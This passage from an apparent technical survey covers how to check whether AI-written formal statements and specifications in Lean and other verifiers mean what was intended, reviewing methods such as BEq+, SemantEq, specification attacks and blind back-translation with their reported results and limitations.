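Each underscore stands for an assumption that the proof never uses. Mathlib already contains both theorems, so the proof of each direction can simply cite the library. Any two statements that have proofs can be shown equivalent this way. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, which anyone can prove equivalent in Lean since Claude's proof of Fermat. The test therefore becomes less reliable as provers improve, because more pairs of statements with different meanings pass it.

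### Restricting the proof: BEq and BEq+

Qi Liu and colleagues tried to solve this in 2025 with a method called BEq, which limits how a program may prove each direction. To derive the candidate from the reference, BEq adds the reference to the file as a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. It then tries `exact?`, a tactic that searches for a single fact to prove the goal. If that fails, a language model may try to write a proof using only eleven tactics. The text of the proof must mention the reference by name. BEq then repeats the process to derive the reference from the candidate.

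Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, replaced the language model with a fixed series of tactics. Their version, BEq+, makes up to three attempts in each direction:

1. Run `exact?`, and accept its proof only if it uses the assumed statement.
2. Match the conclusions of the two statements, then try to prove the assumed statement's hypotheses from the goal's.
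3. Prove the assumed statement's conclusion as an intermediate step, then derive the goal from it.

The test set for BEq+, ProofNetVerif, contains 3,752 AI-written translations of undergraduate exercises, each with a reference translation and a human label for whether it matches the exercise. Of the pairs BEq+ accepted, 98.0% were equivalent (its precision), but it accepted only 48.3% of the equivalent pairs (its recall). Recall fell to 29.6% for the longest third of the references. This makes BEq+ a poor test of a single statement, but it is still useful for ranking translators, because its scores for whole experiments correlated closely with human scores (0.97 over 65 experiments).

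BEq+ sometimes wrongly accepts a pair because it can prove the reference without using anything the candidate says. In one such pair, the reference states that if an integer a divides an integer b among the Gaussian integers (numbers like 2 + 3i), then a divides b among the ordinary integers. The candidate states that if a divides b, then a divides b. To derive the reference from this tautology, BEq+ matches the two conclusions and then has to prove the candidate's hypothesis, that a divides b. This is the same as the reference's conclusion, but a simplification tactic proves it using the library, so the pair passes.

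A stronger prover makes such accidents more common. When Yu and colleagues added a language model to BEq+ and ran it on 2,236 pairs from ProofNetVerif that people had labelled non-equivalent, false acceptances rose from 2 to 16. They also built 50 pairs of unrelated true statements, and BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them, depending on the prover.

### SemantEq: choosing the allowed steps first

Li and colleagues instead decide in advance which steps may lead from one statement to another. Their relation, SemantEq, allows four:

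- **Logical rearrangement** reorganises the parts of a statement without adding or removing any. "P and Q" can become "Q and P".
- **Bridge rewriting** uses a library theorem that is an equation or an "if and only if", and replaces one side with the other. The theorem that addition is commutative turns x + y = z into y + x = z.
- **Change of variables** puts a particular term in place of a "for all" variable, or adds a new "for all" variable.
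- **Structural weakening** makes a statement claim less, for instance by dropping one of two claims joined by "and", or by adding a hypothesis. It also allows the removal of a hypothesis that the others already imply.

Two statements are SemantEq if one chain of such steps leads from the reference to the candidate and another leads back. Both chains are needed because a change of variables or a weakening can lose information. A single chain shows only that its last statement is a rewording, a special case or a weaker version of its first.

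This makes SemantEq an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because a chain can have no steps, symmetric because the definition treats the two directions alike, and transitive because chains from P to Q and from Q to R join into a chain from P to R. Each step also preserves truth, so two statements related by SemantEq are always logically equivalent.

Logically equivalent statements need not be SemantEq, at least if the chain uses no library theorems. For example, no such chain can add "and x = x for every x" to the statement that 0 ≤ x for every natural number x, although the addition is obviously true. Rearrangement, change of variables and weakening are valid whatever the symbols mean, so they can't lead from a statement that is true under some reading of the symbols to one that is false under the same reading. If ≤ stood for a relation that always holds and = for one that never holds,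 the original statement would be true and the longer one false.

Almost everything else depends on the library. Any Mathlib theorem, other than a law of pure logic, counts as a bridge if it concludes with an equation or a biconditional. Li and colleagues assume that such theorems connect different wordings of the same idea. Usually they do, but Mathlib also has Wilson's theorem in this form: for n ≠ 1, n is prime if and only if (n − 1)! leaves remainder −1 on division by n. Few readers would call the remainder condition a rewording of "n is prime".

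The definition also has a deeper gap, because a bridge may have hypotheses whose proofs need the library. Li and colleagues concede that such a bridge can connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent. The definition alone therefore doesn't distinguish the statement about 5 from the one about √2, so programs that apply it must add their own restrictions.

### A worked pair

A problem from the 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that the average of the numbers n·sin n°, for n = 2, 4, …, 180, is cot 1°. The reference multiplies the sum by 1/90, while the candidate divides each term by 90. In ordinary notation, the chain is:

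```
(1/90) · Σ (n · sin n°)  =  cot 1°      reference
(Σ (n · sin n°)) / 90    =  cot 1°      by (1/a) · b = b/a
Σ (n · sin n° / 90)      =  cot 1°      by (Σ aₙ)/c = Σ (aₙ/c), candidate
```

Both steps are bridge rewritings, so the chain also works in reverse. Neither library equation involves sines, and the chain converts the claim from one form to the other without proving the olympiad problem.

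Some pairs need a change of variables. Suppose the reference is about every natural number and the candidate about every integer that is at least 0, and P is some property of integers:

1. For every natural number n, P(n). This is the reference.
2. For every non-negative integer w and every natural number n, P(n). The new variable w does nothing yet.
3. For every non-negative integer w, P(w converted to a natural number and back). The converted w has replaced n.
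4. For every non-negative integer w, P(w). A library equation removes the double conversion.
5. For every integer z, if z ≥ 0 then P(z). This is the candidate, and the last step uses a library biconditional.

The way back uses two other library theorems.

### Reading the proof term

Li and colleagues wrote SemantEq-Eval, a program that searches for these chains without a language model. It takes a median of two seconds per pair on a laptop. The program relies on Lean's own tactics, which may construct a proof in an unintended way, so it inspects the finished proof term rather than the tactic script.

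In one pair from ProofNetVerif, the reference states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open neighbourhoods, while the candidate states only that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint. BEq+ accepts this pair. Its script for deriving the reference names the candidate, but the tactic given that name closes its goal with one of the reference's own hypotheses. A library theorem then proves the rest, so the proof term doesn't contain the candidate.

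SemantEq-Eval applies four checks:

- Before searching, it tries to prove each part of the goal that the assumed statement doesn't contain. If it succeeds, it refuses the pair. "√2 is irrational and 2 + 2 = 4" thus fails against "√2 is irrational".
- Every library fact in the proof term must be of a permitted kind, such as an equation or a biconditional.
- The proof may not derive a contradiction and then conclude the goal from it. Otherwise "some natural number is both even and not even" would match "some real number is both zero and not zero".
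- The program repeats the successful step without the assumed statement. If the goal still has a proof, it discards the result.

### Results on ProofNetVerif

Li and colleagues compared SemantEq-Eval with BEq+ on the 1,303 test pairs that compile on their version of Lean. They also reviewed the pairs labelled equivalent and changed 102 labels to non-equivalent, so there are two sets of results:

| Labels | Program | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs accepted | Precision | Recall |
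|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 471 | 0 of 832 | 100% | 51.4% |
| Published | BEq+ | 230 of 471 | 8 of 832 | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Revised | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 369 | 0 of 934 | 100% | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 of 369 | 10 of 934 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

SemantEq-Eval is slightly better under both sets, though it isn't error-free either. Li and colleagues know of one false acceptance in the part of the benchmark they didn't score.

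The revised labels deserve some caution because Li and colleagues made 88 of the 102 changes after rechecking pairs that their own programs had failed to accept, which was bound to raise those programs' recall. They did not review the pairs labelled non-equivalent. But BEq+ gains almost as much from the revision. Yu and colleagues also reviewed only pairs labelled equivalent, but they drew them from both parts of the benchmark and applied a different standard. They disputed an even larger share of the labels (340 of 1,127).

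One reason for so many disputes is that the published labels compare the candidate with the exercise, not with the reference. For example, in one exercise from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook, the reader must prove that a lower bound of a non-empty set is at most any upper bound. The reference covers partial orders, in which some elements may not be comparable, while the candidate covers only linear orders. Rudin's ordered sets are linear, so the candidate is faithful to the book but weaker than the reference.

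A second test used 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to be difficult. Half came from ProofNetVerif, including all ten that BEq+ had wrongly accepted. Li and colleagues constructed the other half by adding an easily proved claim to a statement, by pairing it with a neighbouring theorem or an unrelated fact, or by using contradictory hypotheses. SemantEq-Eval accepted none of the 100. BEq+ accepted 54, but this isn't its general error rate, because ten of those pairs were included because it had already accepted them. With all four checks switched off, SemantEq-Eval accepted 35, so both the restricted search and the checks help it reject non-equivalent pairs.

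### Proofs written by a language model

Giving SemantEq-Eval more time hardly helps. It accepted 266 of 407 equivalent pairs at first, and only three more with almost nine times as much computing. Many of the remaining pairs need a proof that constructs a new object or establishes an equation missing from the library, and the program can't do either.

A language model can prove two formal statements from each other even when they don't say the same thing. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write proofs for these 407 pairs and for 104 that they had judged non-equivalent. The model proved both directions for 43 of the 104 when the prompt asked only for the shortest proof that compiled, and for 45 when the prompt set no style. A test that only required the proofs to compile would have accepted all of these as equivalent.

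A second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, therefore reads each finished proof term. For example, it allows a proof to use a library equation to rewrite the assumed statement into the goal, but not to prove the goal outright. It also checks what the proof applies the assumed statement to. In Rudin's exercise, the model derived the partial-order theorem from the linear-order one by applying the linear-order theorem to truth values, with false below true. This gave "true ≤ (x ≤ y)", which means x ≤ y, the conclusion of the partial-order theorem. The audit rejects the proof because the reference does not involve an ordering of truth values.

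The audit certified 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs when the prompt told the model to derive every part of the goal from the assumed statement. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under any prompt.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the 104 pairs came up for review because the search had not accepted them and the audit had not certified both directions, so a pair the audit had wrongly accepted was much less likely to be included. Li and colleagues did not run the audit on the pairs that the benchmark had labelled non-equivalent from the start. The search made no false acceptances among 832 such pairs, and that result doesn't have the same selection problem.

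### Sage and 91 olympiad problems

*Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI translator built at Huawei. It compares 91 of the translator's formal statements of International Mathematical Olympiad problems with human-written references from Compfiles, a community collection. All 91 had already compiled and passed a check by an AI judge, so the results don't measure how often the translator is right.

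For each pair, a language model tried to prove in Lean that the two statements are equivalent. A proof counted only if it met four conditions:

1. It proves exactly "reference if and only if candidate".
2. It leaves all the definitions unchanged.
3. It depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it can't use either statement's placeholder as a proof.
4. A language model confirms that it derives each statement from the other and doesn't prove the two separately.

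| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Certified equivalent | 70 |
| Different representations, nothing proved either way | 11 |
| Defect or placeholder in the reference | 8 |
| Both statements proved separately | 1 |
| Error in Sage's statement only | 1 |

Sage's one clear error was the familiar mistake of using natural-number subtraction, which stops at zero. In one of the 11 undecided pairs, the reference and Sage use different types for points in the plane.

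The eight faulty references are the most useful finding for a reviewer. A 1972 problem is to find two disjoint subsets with equal sums in a set of ten numbers, but the reference doesn't require the subsets to be non-empty, so two empty subsets satisfy it. A 2017 reference omits the last term of a sum, which makes the statement false. A 2022 reference is false when a set of primes is empty. Two others have a placeholder in the statement itself. Sage's version was also faulty in two of the eight cases.

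The fourth condition is the weak point because it relies on another language model's opinion to rule out two unrelated proofs. Such proofs are a real possibility now that AI provers can solve Olympiad problems. SemantEq-ProofAudit replaces the model's opinion with fixed rules about the proof term.

### What an acceptance or a rejection leaves open

All these methods need a trusted reference, and a candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference will pass. If an AI system had also failed to exclude empty subsets from the 1972 problem, its statement would have matched the reference. The risk is considerable, because Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 formal statements in ProofNet and had to correct them before using the statements as references.

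A rejection doesn't prove that two statements differ. Of the 77 equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues' audit failed to certify with the best prompt, 20 lacked a working proof in at least one direction, and in the other 57 the audit rejected a valid proof. Yu and colleagues' program, ACE, labels failed searches "inconclusive", which is more accurate, but its "inequivalent" verdict also may not mean that the statements differ. ACE compares the statements' hypotheses and conclusions separately, and it declared about 32% of the pairs that its developers consider equivalent to be inequivalent. In one of these pairs, the candidate only replaces the term "nilpotent" with its definition.

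Sometimes the disagreement is about what should count as the same statement. A 1983 olympiad problem asks for all functions from the positive reals to the positive reals that satisfy two conditions, and the only answer is 1/x. The reference formalization builds positivity into the function's type. The candidate formalization uses functions on all the reals and lists positivity as a third condition, so it also claims that 1/x is positive when x is. Li and colleagues had a proof that the two statements are logically equivalent, but their audit kept rejecting the pair, and they relabelled it as non-equivalent. When they turned positivity into a hypothesis, both directions of the equivalence passed. Most mathematicians would probably accept either version.

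A reviewer can learn more from a rejection by checking each direction of implication separately. If the audit certifies only that the reference implies the candidate, the candidate may be a special case or have an extra hypothesis. If it certifies only that the candidate implies the reference, the candidate may claim more than the reference.

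## Specifications of software: the model and the required properties

Most software has no trusted reference to compare a specification with, so a reviewer has to judge the specification itself. A proof about a program uses a model, which is a mathematical description of the program and its data, and assumptions about the program's surroundings, such as its inputs and the behaviour of the libraries it calls. The proof shows that the model has the required properties if the assumptions hold. If the model, the assumptions or the properties are wrong, the proof can be valid but have little to do with the software people run.

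### A sorting function that loses its input

Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. This program meets it:

```
def sort (_ : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem sort_ordered (l : List ℕ) : (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns the empty list. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that every item is at most as large as each later item, which is true of an empty list because there is nothing to compare.

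To repair the specification, the author has to connect the output to the input. It isn't enough to require that a number occur in one list exactly when it occurs in the other, because a program could then turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. If the author also requires equal lengths, the program can still return [1, 1, 2]. Each number has to occur equally often in both lists, a condition that Lean's library calls `Perm`, short for permutation:

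```
def IsSortOf (output input : List ℕ) : Prop :=
  output.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ output.Perm input
```

Now exactly one output is correct for each input. If the function instead sorts records by one field, such as customers by age, customers of the same age can come out in any order. A caller who needs them to keep their original order has to add a condition to the specification.

The repaired specification doesn't limit the running time. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds an ordered one would meet the specification, even though twenty different items have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements.

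### Modelling choices that a reviewer needs to see

The sorting example uses ℕ, which has no largest number. Most programs store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large wraps around. Lean's `UInt8` type, for example, holds only the numbers from 0 to 255:

```
example : ((200 + 100) / 2 : ℕ) = 150 := rfl
example : ((200 + 100) / 2 : UInt8) = 22 := by decide
```

In the second line, 200 + 100 wraps around to 44. A proof that a function computes averages correctly for ℕ doesn't apply to a program with 8-bit numbers unless the author also proves that the sum stays below 256.

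Even a tiny program can involve many such choices. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, used AI to write formal specifications for 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. One report concerns Django, a framework for building websites. When Django deleted a database record by its fastest route, the corresponding object in memory kept its old identifier. The fix is a single line that clears it. The most detailed specification of that line amounts to this:

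```
Before:      the object has an identifier from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1
If deleted:  the database carried out one deletion, for that identifier;
             the function returns the number of rows removed;
             the object's identifier is now empty
If refused:  the object's identifier is unchanged
```

The first line is a precondition, which limits the inputs the proof covers, so the proof does not cover objects without an identifier. A precondition that excludes inputs the real program will receive makes the proof easier and the result less useful.

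The last line deals with failure. Ma and colleagues also wrote a Lean specification of this fix, but it omits the case where the database rejects the operation, so it allows a program that clears the identifier while the record still exists.

Reviewers also need to check whether a specification requires termination. The more detailed specification is for Nagini, which verifies Python programs annotated with formal conditions. Unless the author requires a proof of termination, Nagini checks only what is true when a function returns, so a function that loops forever would meet any such specification.

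Nagini can't analyse Django's database code, so the specification has an axiom about it. Ma and colleagues tested their axioms by running the real library functions, which can expose a false axiom but can't prove that an axiom is true. For the 500 bugs, they needed 264 axioms in Nagini but only 3 in Lean, where an author can usually define a library function instead of assuming facts about it. A reviewer then has to check whether the definition matches the library.

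Concurrency, in which several processes use the same data at once, is easy to forget because the specification of a single function usually doesn't mention other processes. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, proves that a bank transfer leaves the total amount of money unchanged. Suppose account A holds 100 and two transfers start at the same moment, one of 30 to account B and one of 50 to account C. Both processes read the balance of A as 100. The first writes 70, and the second replaces that with 50. B and C have gained 80 while A has lost 50, so the total has grown by 30. This doesn't contradict Farchi's proof, which treats each transfer as a single step. An author who wants to allow simultaneous transfers has to model the reads and writes within each transfer, or state the assumption that the database prevents transfers from overlapping.

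The proof may also cover only what happens after a parser has read the input. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example with Sundance, a solver (a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold at once). Sundance ignored commands that withdraw a condition, so it reported a contradiction that depended on a withdrawn condition and wrote a proof of it. A verified checker accepted the proof, which was valid but concerned a different problem from the one in the file.

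The verified model may not be the code that runs. Ma and colleagues verify a model of each fix, but the project runs an ordinary Python patch. They compare the two on generated inputs, usually at least 100,000. If the model is in Lean, an AI agent first translates it into Python, and they consider that translation the weakest part of their guarantee.

### Attacking a specification

Ma and colleagues first tested each specification mechanically, requiring the fixed program to verify against it and the buggy one to fail. They also made small changes to the fixed programs, such as swapping one operator for another, and the verifiers rejected about 99% of the altered versions.

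AI agents then tested each specification for strength and faithfulness. To test strength, an agent wrote a program that a reader of the bug report would call wrong and tried to get it past the verifier. To test faithfulness, an agent looked for a situation in which the specification required something the report didn't, or permitted something the report ruled out.

The agents' attack on strength showed that an early specification of the Django deletion was too weak. Two wrong programs met it by looking up the database's own record of deletions, which takes an extra query when the fast route is supposed to make only one. Ma and colleagues rewrote the specification so that no program could read the record, and the agents tried again with twenty programs. The verifier rejected eighteen, the tools couldn't translate another, and the last one verified. That program cleared the identifier before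 the deletion and restored it if the database refused. It also passed Django's tests, so it was a correct alternative and not a sign that the specification was still too weak.

They also inserted the claim `False` just before the correct program returns and confirmed that the verifier rejected it. If the verifier had accepted the claim, either the preconditions would have been contradictory or the program could never have reached that point, and surviving the attacks would have shown nothing.

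### Specifications written by an AI solver

These attacks improved the specifications in the benchmark. Ma and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the bug reports and had it write its own specifications. A panel of three AI judges could run the verifier and compare each specification with the real fix. When the model only had to write a specification, the panel rejected about 40% of those in Lean and in Velvet, a verification language built on Lean, and about half of those in Nagini. When the model also had to fix the bug, a panel using a stronger model rejected 63.6% of 2,000 specifications in Nagini. The two Nagini figures aren't strictly comparable because the judges differed.

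Nearly all the rejected specifications left out some of the required behaviour. One bug report was about a date form in Django that crashed if someone entered an enormous year. Django's developers made the form return the text "0-0-0", which it then rejects as an invalid date. Claude's fix returned the enormous year followed by "-1-1". Claude's specification distinguished a valid date from a fallback but didn't specify the fallback's text. Both fixes meet that specification, so Claude had a valid proof for a patch that failed Django's tests.

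The judges had an advantage over Claude because they had seen the developers' fix. Sometimes nobody could have inferred the fix from the report. For example, a report about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, proposed limiting a value to at most 1, but the developers set it to infinity, so a specification faithful to the report would be wrong about the code. Ma and colleagues had to disclose an unguessable detail like this in 17 of their 500 Nagini specifications, which is too few to explain most of the rejections.

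A good specification can help AI fix bugs. On one benchmark, Claude fixed 85% of the bugs unaided and between 94% and 96% when given the benchmark's specification. Writing its own specification first didn't help. On a second benchmark with much larger patches, Claude fixed 56% to 60% of the bugs with the supplied specifications and 61% without them. Those specifications cover the core of each change, and Ma and colleagues suspect that they drew the model's attention away from the rest.

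### Proofs about wrong specifications

Proving a theorem about a specification can expose some mistakes in it. *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline in which AI models write Lean specifications for programming exercises. Each specification states the required property twice, once in a form suited to proofs and once as a program that Lean can run on test cases. A theorem states that the two versions agree on every valid input.

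For sorting, one version of the specification could be `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` and the other a loop that compares each item with the next. The two agree on every list, and Lean would accept a proof of that, but neither requires the output to contain the input's items.

One of the researchers reviewed 300 specifications that had passed all the tests and a check by AI judges, and found errors in 21. In nine of these, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so they did agree, and proving that they agreed did not reveal it. Attempts to prove the accompanying programs correct exposed one more error, bringing the total to 22.

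Proof attempts found mistakes that the tests had missed. When Wang and colleagues tried to prove agreement for all 3,037 exercises, they found errors in 31 statements. Most were in the version written for proofs, which the tests never run.

They also trained two models to write specifications. The two versions provably agreed in 99.2% of the specifications that passed the automatic checks, but human reviewers confirmed only 90 of a sample of 100. All the errors were in the definition of a valid input. The agreement theorem is unlikely to expose such errors because it covers only the inputs that the definition counts as valid.

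### Checkers that AI agents built for solvers

If a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it, but if it reports that none exists, there is no solution to check. Philipp, who works at the security company secunet, therefore had solvers write proofs that no solution exists and AI agents build verified checkers for those proofs. The agents wrote every definition, proof and line of code, mostly in Isabelle and Rust, as well as the specifications. A person reviewed the specifications to check that they matched what was intended. They were then frozen so that the agents building the checkers couldn't weaken them.

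Separate AI agents also searched for counterexamples, because a frozen specification can still be wrong. The hardest specification to get right defines the meaning of an intermediate language used by Verus, the tool that verifies the Rust checkers. It failed four of its six reviews, although the agents' own validation program reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, an agent got a false proof past every check by using a specially constructed name. Two trusted parts of the software split the name differently, so they weren't checking the same formula.

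Published standards had mistakes too. SMT-LIB, the standard input language for many solvers, has a misplaced parenthesis in its definition of one operation. Read literally, its text on converting bits to floating-point numbers gives different results from the widely used solver z3 on 12,867 inputs. Philipp's specifications follow the intended meaning, and the reviews recorded where that differs from the text.

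The main theorem about one checker has a limitation similar to that of the first sorting specification. It states only that if the checker accepts a proof, the formula has no solution, so a checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it. Only 14 worked examples and the benchmark runs test whether the checker accepts the proofs it should.

The proof also has to cover the output the user sees. The correctness proof for an early version of one proof checker did not cover the code that prints the verdict. When that code was deliberately changed to swap the two outcomes, the correctness proof still passed, even though the checker now printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The theorem now covers the choice of which verdict to print, but not the few functions that print it.

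Philipp lists what users still have to trust:

- Isabelle's kernel and the software that turns its definitions into programs
- the compilers
- Verus's standard library and the first stages of its translation of Rust programs
- the parsers
- the code that prints verdicts
- the specifications, including the copies of the Isabelle definitions written for Verus
- the tools that protect the specifications from changes

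Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus used, each of which lets it accept a false claim. A second checker that doesn't depend on Verus reduces this risk. Nearly all the agents run the same AI model, so an author and a reviewer may misunderstand a specification in the same way, and this weakness in the reviews is harder to fix.

### Restating a specification in simpler terms

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, starts from the problem that a formal specification can be as hard to read as code. Hickey directed AI agents that built a compiler, a small program for running several tasks at once, and a processor chip. The agents had to supply tests and certificates along with each program, its specification and the proof. A certificate restates the specification in simpler vocabulary, and Lean checks a proof that the specification implies it. The certificate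 may therefore claim less than the agents proved but never more, which translating the specification back into English doesn't guarantee.

The certificate for a sorting function could be that the output is as long as the input:

```
theorem keeps_length (sort : List ℕ → List ℕ)
    (h : ∀ l, IsSortOf (sort l) l) (l : List ℕ) :
    (sort l).length = l.length :=
  (h l).2.length_eq
```

Here `h` is the full specification, and the certificate is the equation after the colon. The certificate doesn't follow from the original specification, which the empty list satisfies, so an agent that tried to prove it from there would fail. But the certificate "the output is in order" follows from both specifications, and a reader who saw only that one wouldn't notice that the original is incomplete. So it is better for the reader to choose some of the certificates. Hickey's most familiar kind of certificate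 is an ordinary test turned into a theorem, for example that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3].

Hickey also has the requirements written in ordinary language before any code exists. Agents look for gaps and contradictions in them, and a person settles the open questions in a recorded interview. A theorem may depend on unproved assumptions, but the author has to name each one in the statement and mark it as either something to prove later or something outside the project's scope, such as the physics of semiconductors.

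The chip shows why it helps to describe the evidence for each part separately. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the generated part of the hardware design, and other programs compare the design with the final circuit. In the version submitted for manufacture on August 10, 2026, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (elements that each store one bit) came from designs checked in Lean. The other 614 came from code that AI agents wrote directly in a hardware language. Someone who knew only that the project extended from application to silicon could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole chip.

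This was one project by a specialist in formal methods. It shows that AI agents can produce such certificates, but Hickey didn't test whether people who read them find more errors.

### Is a specification easier to get right than a program?

A sceptic could object that formal verification only replaces one code review with another. People and AI systems can forget cases or choose bad definitions in a formal specification, just as they can in a program. They can also simplify a program to make it easier to verify, and so remove the part with the bug. A reader who hears that a program has a proof may also check the program less carefully.

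The usual reply is that careful review is more worthwhile for a specification because it is shorter than the program and changes less often. For example, Philipp's checker and its proof take up 7,677 lines of Rust, while the theorem about the checker fits on one line and uses standard definitions of a formula and a solution. The checker could become much faster without any change to the theorem.

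Farchi makes the same case with the bank transfers. An AI model wrote the first program, which had 106 lines. After Farchi added scheduled and recurring transfers, it had 265, but neither the theorem that the total stays constant nor its proof changed. However, the proof is about the written specification, and Farchi doesn't prove that either program meets it. The theorem is also weak, because a bank that ignored every scheduled transfer would still keep its total constant.

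Farchi's own review found a more serious omission. The AI model's formal version of the transfer rules didn't require the person named as the payer to own the account. The proof didn't expose this because the total stays the same whoever owns the money.

Another gap, which Farchi doesn't mention, is that the theorem about a single transfer doesn't require the two accounts to be different. Suppose somebody transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to the same account. A program that reads both balances first, then writes 70 for the payer and 130 for the recipient, leaves 130 in the account. Farchi's program compares the totals before and after each transfer, so it would catch this error if it happened during a test. But the AI-written list of cases to test, which Farchi reviewed and judged adequate, specifies transfers between distinct accounts.

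For small repairs to existing software, the specification is often longer than the code. The median fix in Ma and colleagues' main benchmark adds four lines of code, while their Nagini files contain on average about 29 lines of specification and 21 lines of program. The specifications were also less stable than the code. After their experiments, Ma and colleagues revised 449 of the 500 Nagini specifications, nearly all of them in substance, but the fixes those specifications describe stayed the same.

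The reply is most convincing when people can state what a program should achieve without describing how it works, as they can for sorting or checking a proof. It is weaker for software like Django's date form, whose required behaviour includes the string "0-0-0", a convention that no general principle would predict. The specification has to repeat each such detail, and a reviewer needs to know the software nearly as well as its developers to notice that one is missing.

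## Reviewing a statement for its meaning

A reviewer without a trusted formal statement has to compare the Lean code with the paper, textbook or requirement it came from. There are several ways to do this, and each catches different mistakes.

### One wrong definition, ten checks

A sequence converges to L if, for every ε > 0, there is a position N from which every term is within ε of L. Suppose an AI system writes this instead:

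```
def ConvergesTo (a : ℕ → ℝ) (L : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ N : ℕ, ∀ ε : ℝ, 0 < ε → ∀ n : ℕ, N ≤ n → |a n - L| < ε
```

Here N comes before ε, so a single N has to work for every ε. From position N on, each term's distance from L is less than every positive number, which means the term equals L. Under this definition, only sequences that eventually become constant converge, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … does not.

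In a blind back-translation, a reader who hasn't seen the source, usually an AI model, translates the Lean code into ordinary language, and a second reader compares the result with the source. Other checks use Lean itself. The reviewer picks well-known examples and non-examples of a definition, or test lemmas that any correct definition must satisfy, and has an AI system try to prove them. A failed attempt shows little, but a proof of the opposite shows that the definition is wrong. For a theorem, the reviewer can look for a witness, an object that meets all the hypotheses, which shows that they can all hold at once. A counterexample search tests a statement on many inputs, and an adversarial reviewer tries to derive something absurd from it.

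| Check | Applied to `ConvergesTo` | Finds the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind back-translation | "From some position on, every term is closer to L than any positive number" | Yes, if the translation is literal |
| Example | 5, 5, 5, … converges to 5 | No |
| Example | 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to 0 | Yes |
| Non-example | 0, 1, 0, 1, … has no limit | No |
| Test lemma | No sequence has two limits | No |
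| Test lemma | Every bounded increasing sequence converges | Yes |
| Witness | Some sequence converges | No |
| Counterexample search | If a converges to L, then a² converges to L² | No |
| Adversarial reviewer | Every convergent sequence reaches its limit | Yes |
| Expert reading | N comes before ε | Yes |

The back-translation could also fail, because the name and the pattern of symbols are so familiar that a careless translator might just write "a converges to L". Giving the definition a meaningless name before translating it makes this less likely.

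This definition is too strict, so it passes every test that uses a sequence that should not converge. A definition that is too loose might require only that the terms keep coming back close to L. Under that definition, 1, 1/2, 1/3, … would correctly converge to 0, but 0, 1, 0, 1, … would have two limits, 0 and 1. A reviewer therefore needs to test sequences that should converge as well as sequences that should not.

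Kallel and El Louadi offer expert readers a checklist of six things to examine: the order of quantifiers, deliberate reformulations, local definitions, restricted domains, hypotheses that may hold only for an object other than the intended one, and home-made models of computation. They haven't yet tried it on a large collection.

### How well blind back-translation works

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) built and evaluated a back-translation tool. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, describes the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares that description with the requirement without seeing the formal statement. Hiding the requirement is meant to keep a model that has read "remove the front element" from describing the code as doing that whether or not it does. In one case the specification required the output to equal `a[0..a.Length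 - 1]`. The first model correctly described this as everything except the last element, and the second reported that the wrong end was missing.

The test set has 3,234 pairs in Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications. Amster and colleagues made the unfaithful pairs by altering one side of a faithful pair. A judge could score well just by spotting edits, so they also rewrote 1,029 formal statements without changing their meaning, for example by turning P into "true and P". Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs a method accepts and the percentage of unfaithful pairs it rejects.

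| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of claimcheck's advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. On Lean, it rejected 88.4% of the unfaithful statements, while the single model with the list rejected 95.9%, so claimcheck let through nearly three times as many. A reviewer who mainly wants to avoid accepting a wrong theorem would do better with the single model.

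Hiding the requirement from the translator helps: when the translator could see it, the share of unfaithful pairs that claimcheck rejected fell by 6 to 9 points. How much back-translation helps depends on the judge. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal statement, the weakest judge gained up to 27 points over a single call, while the strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored within a point of what it achieved alone with the list.

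The benchmark is also fairly easy. In 92% of the unfaithful Isabelle pairs, the formal statement asserts the opposite of the correct one. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier test, Mathesis, which used Lean statements written by models and labelled by people. In that test, back-translation scored 0.65 and a direct judge scored 0.85 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

### Back-translation for human reviewers

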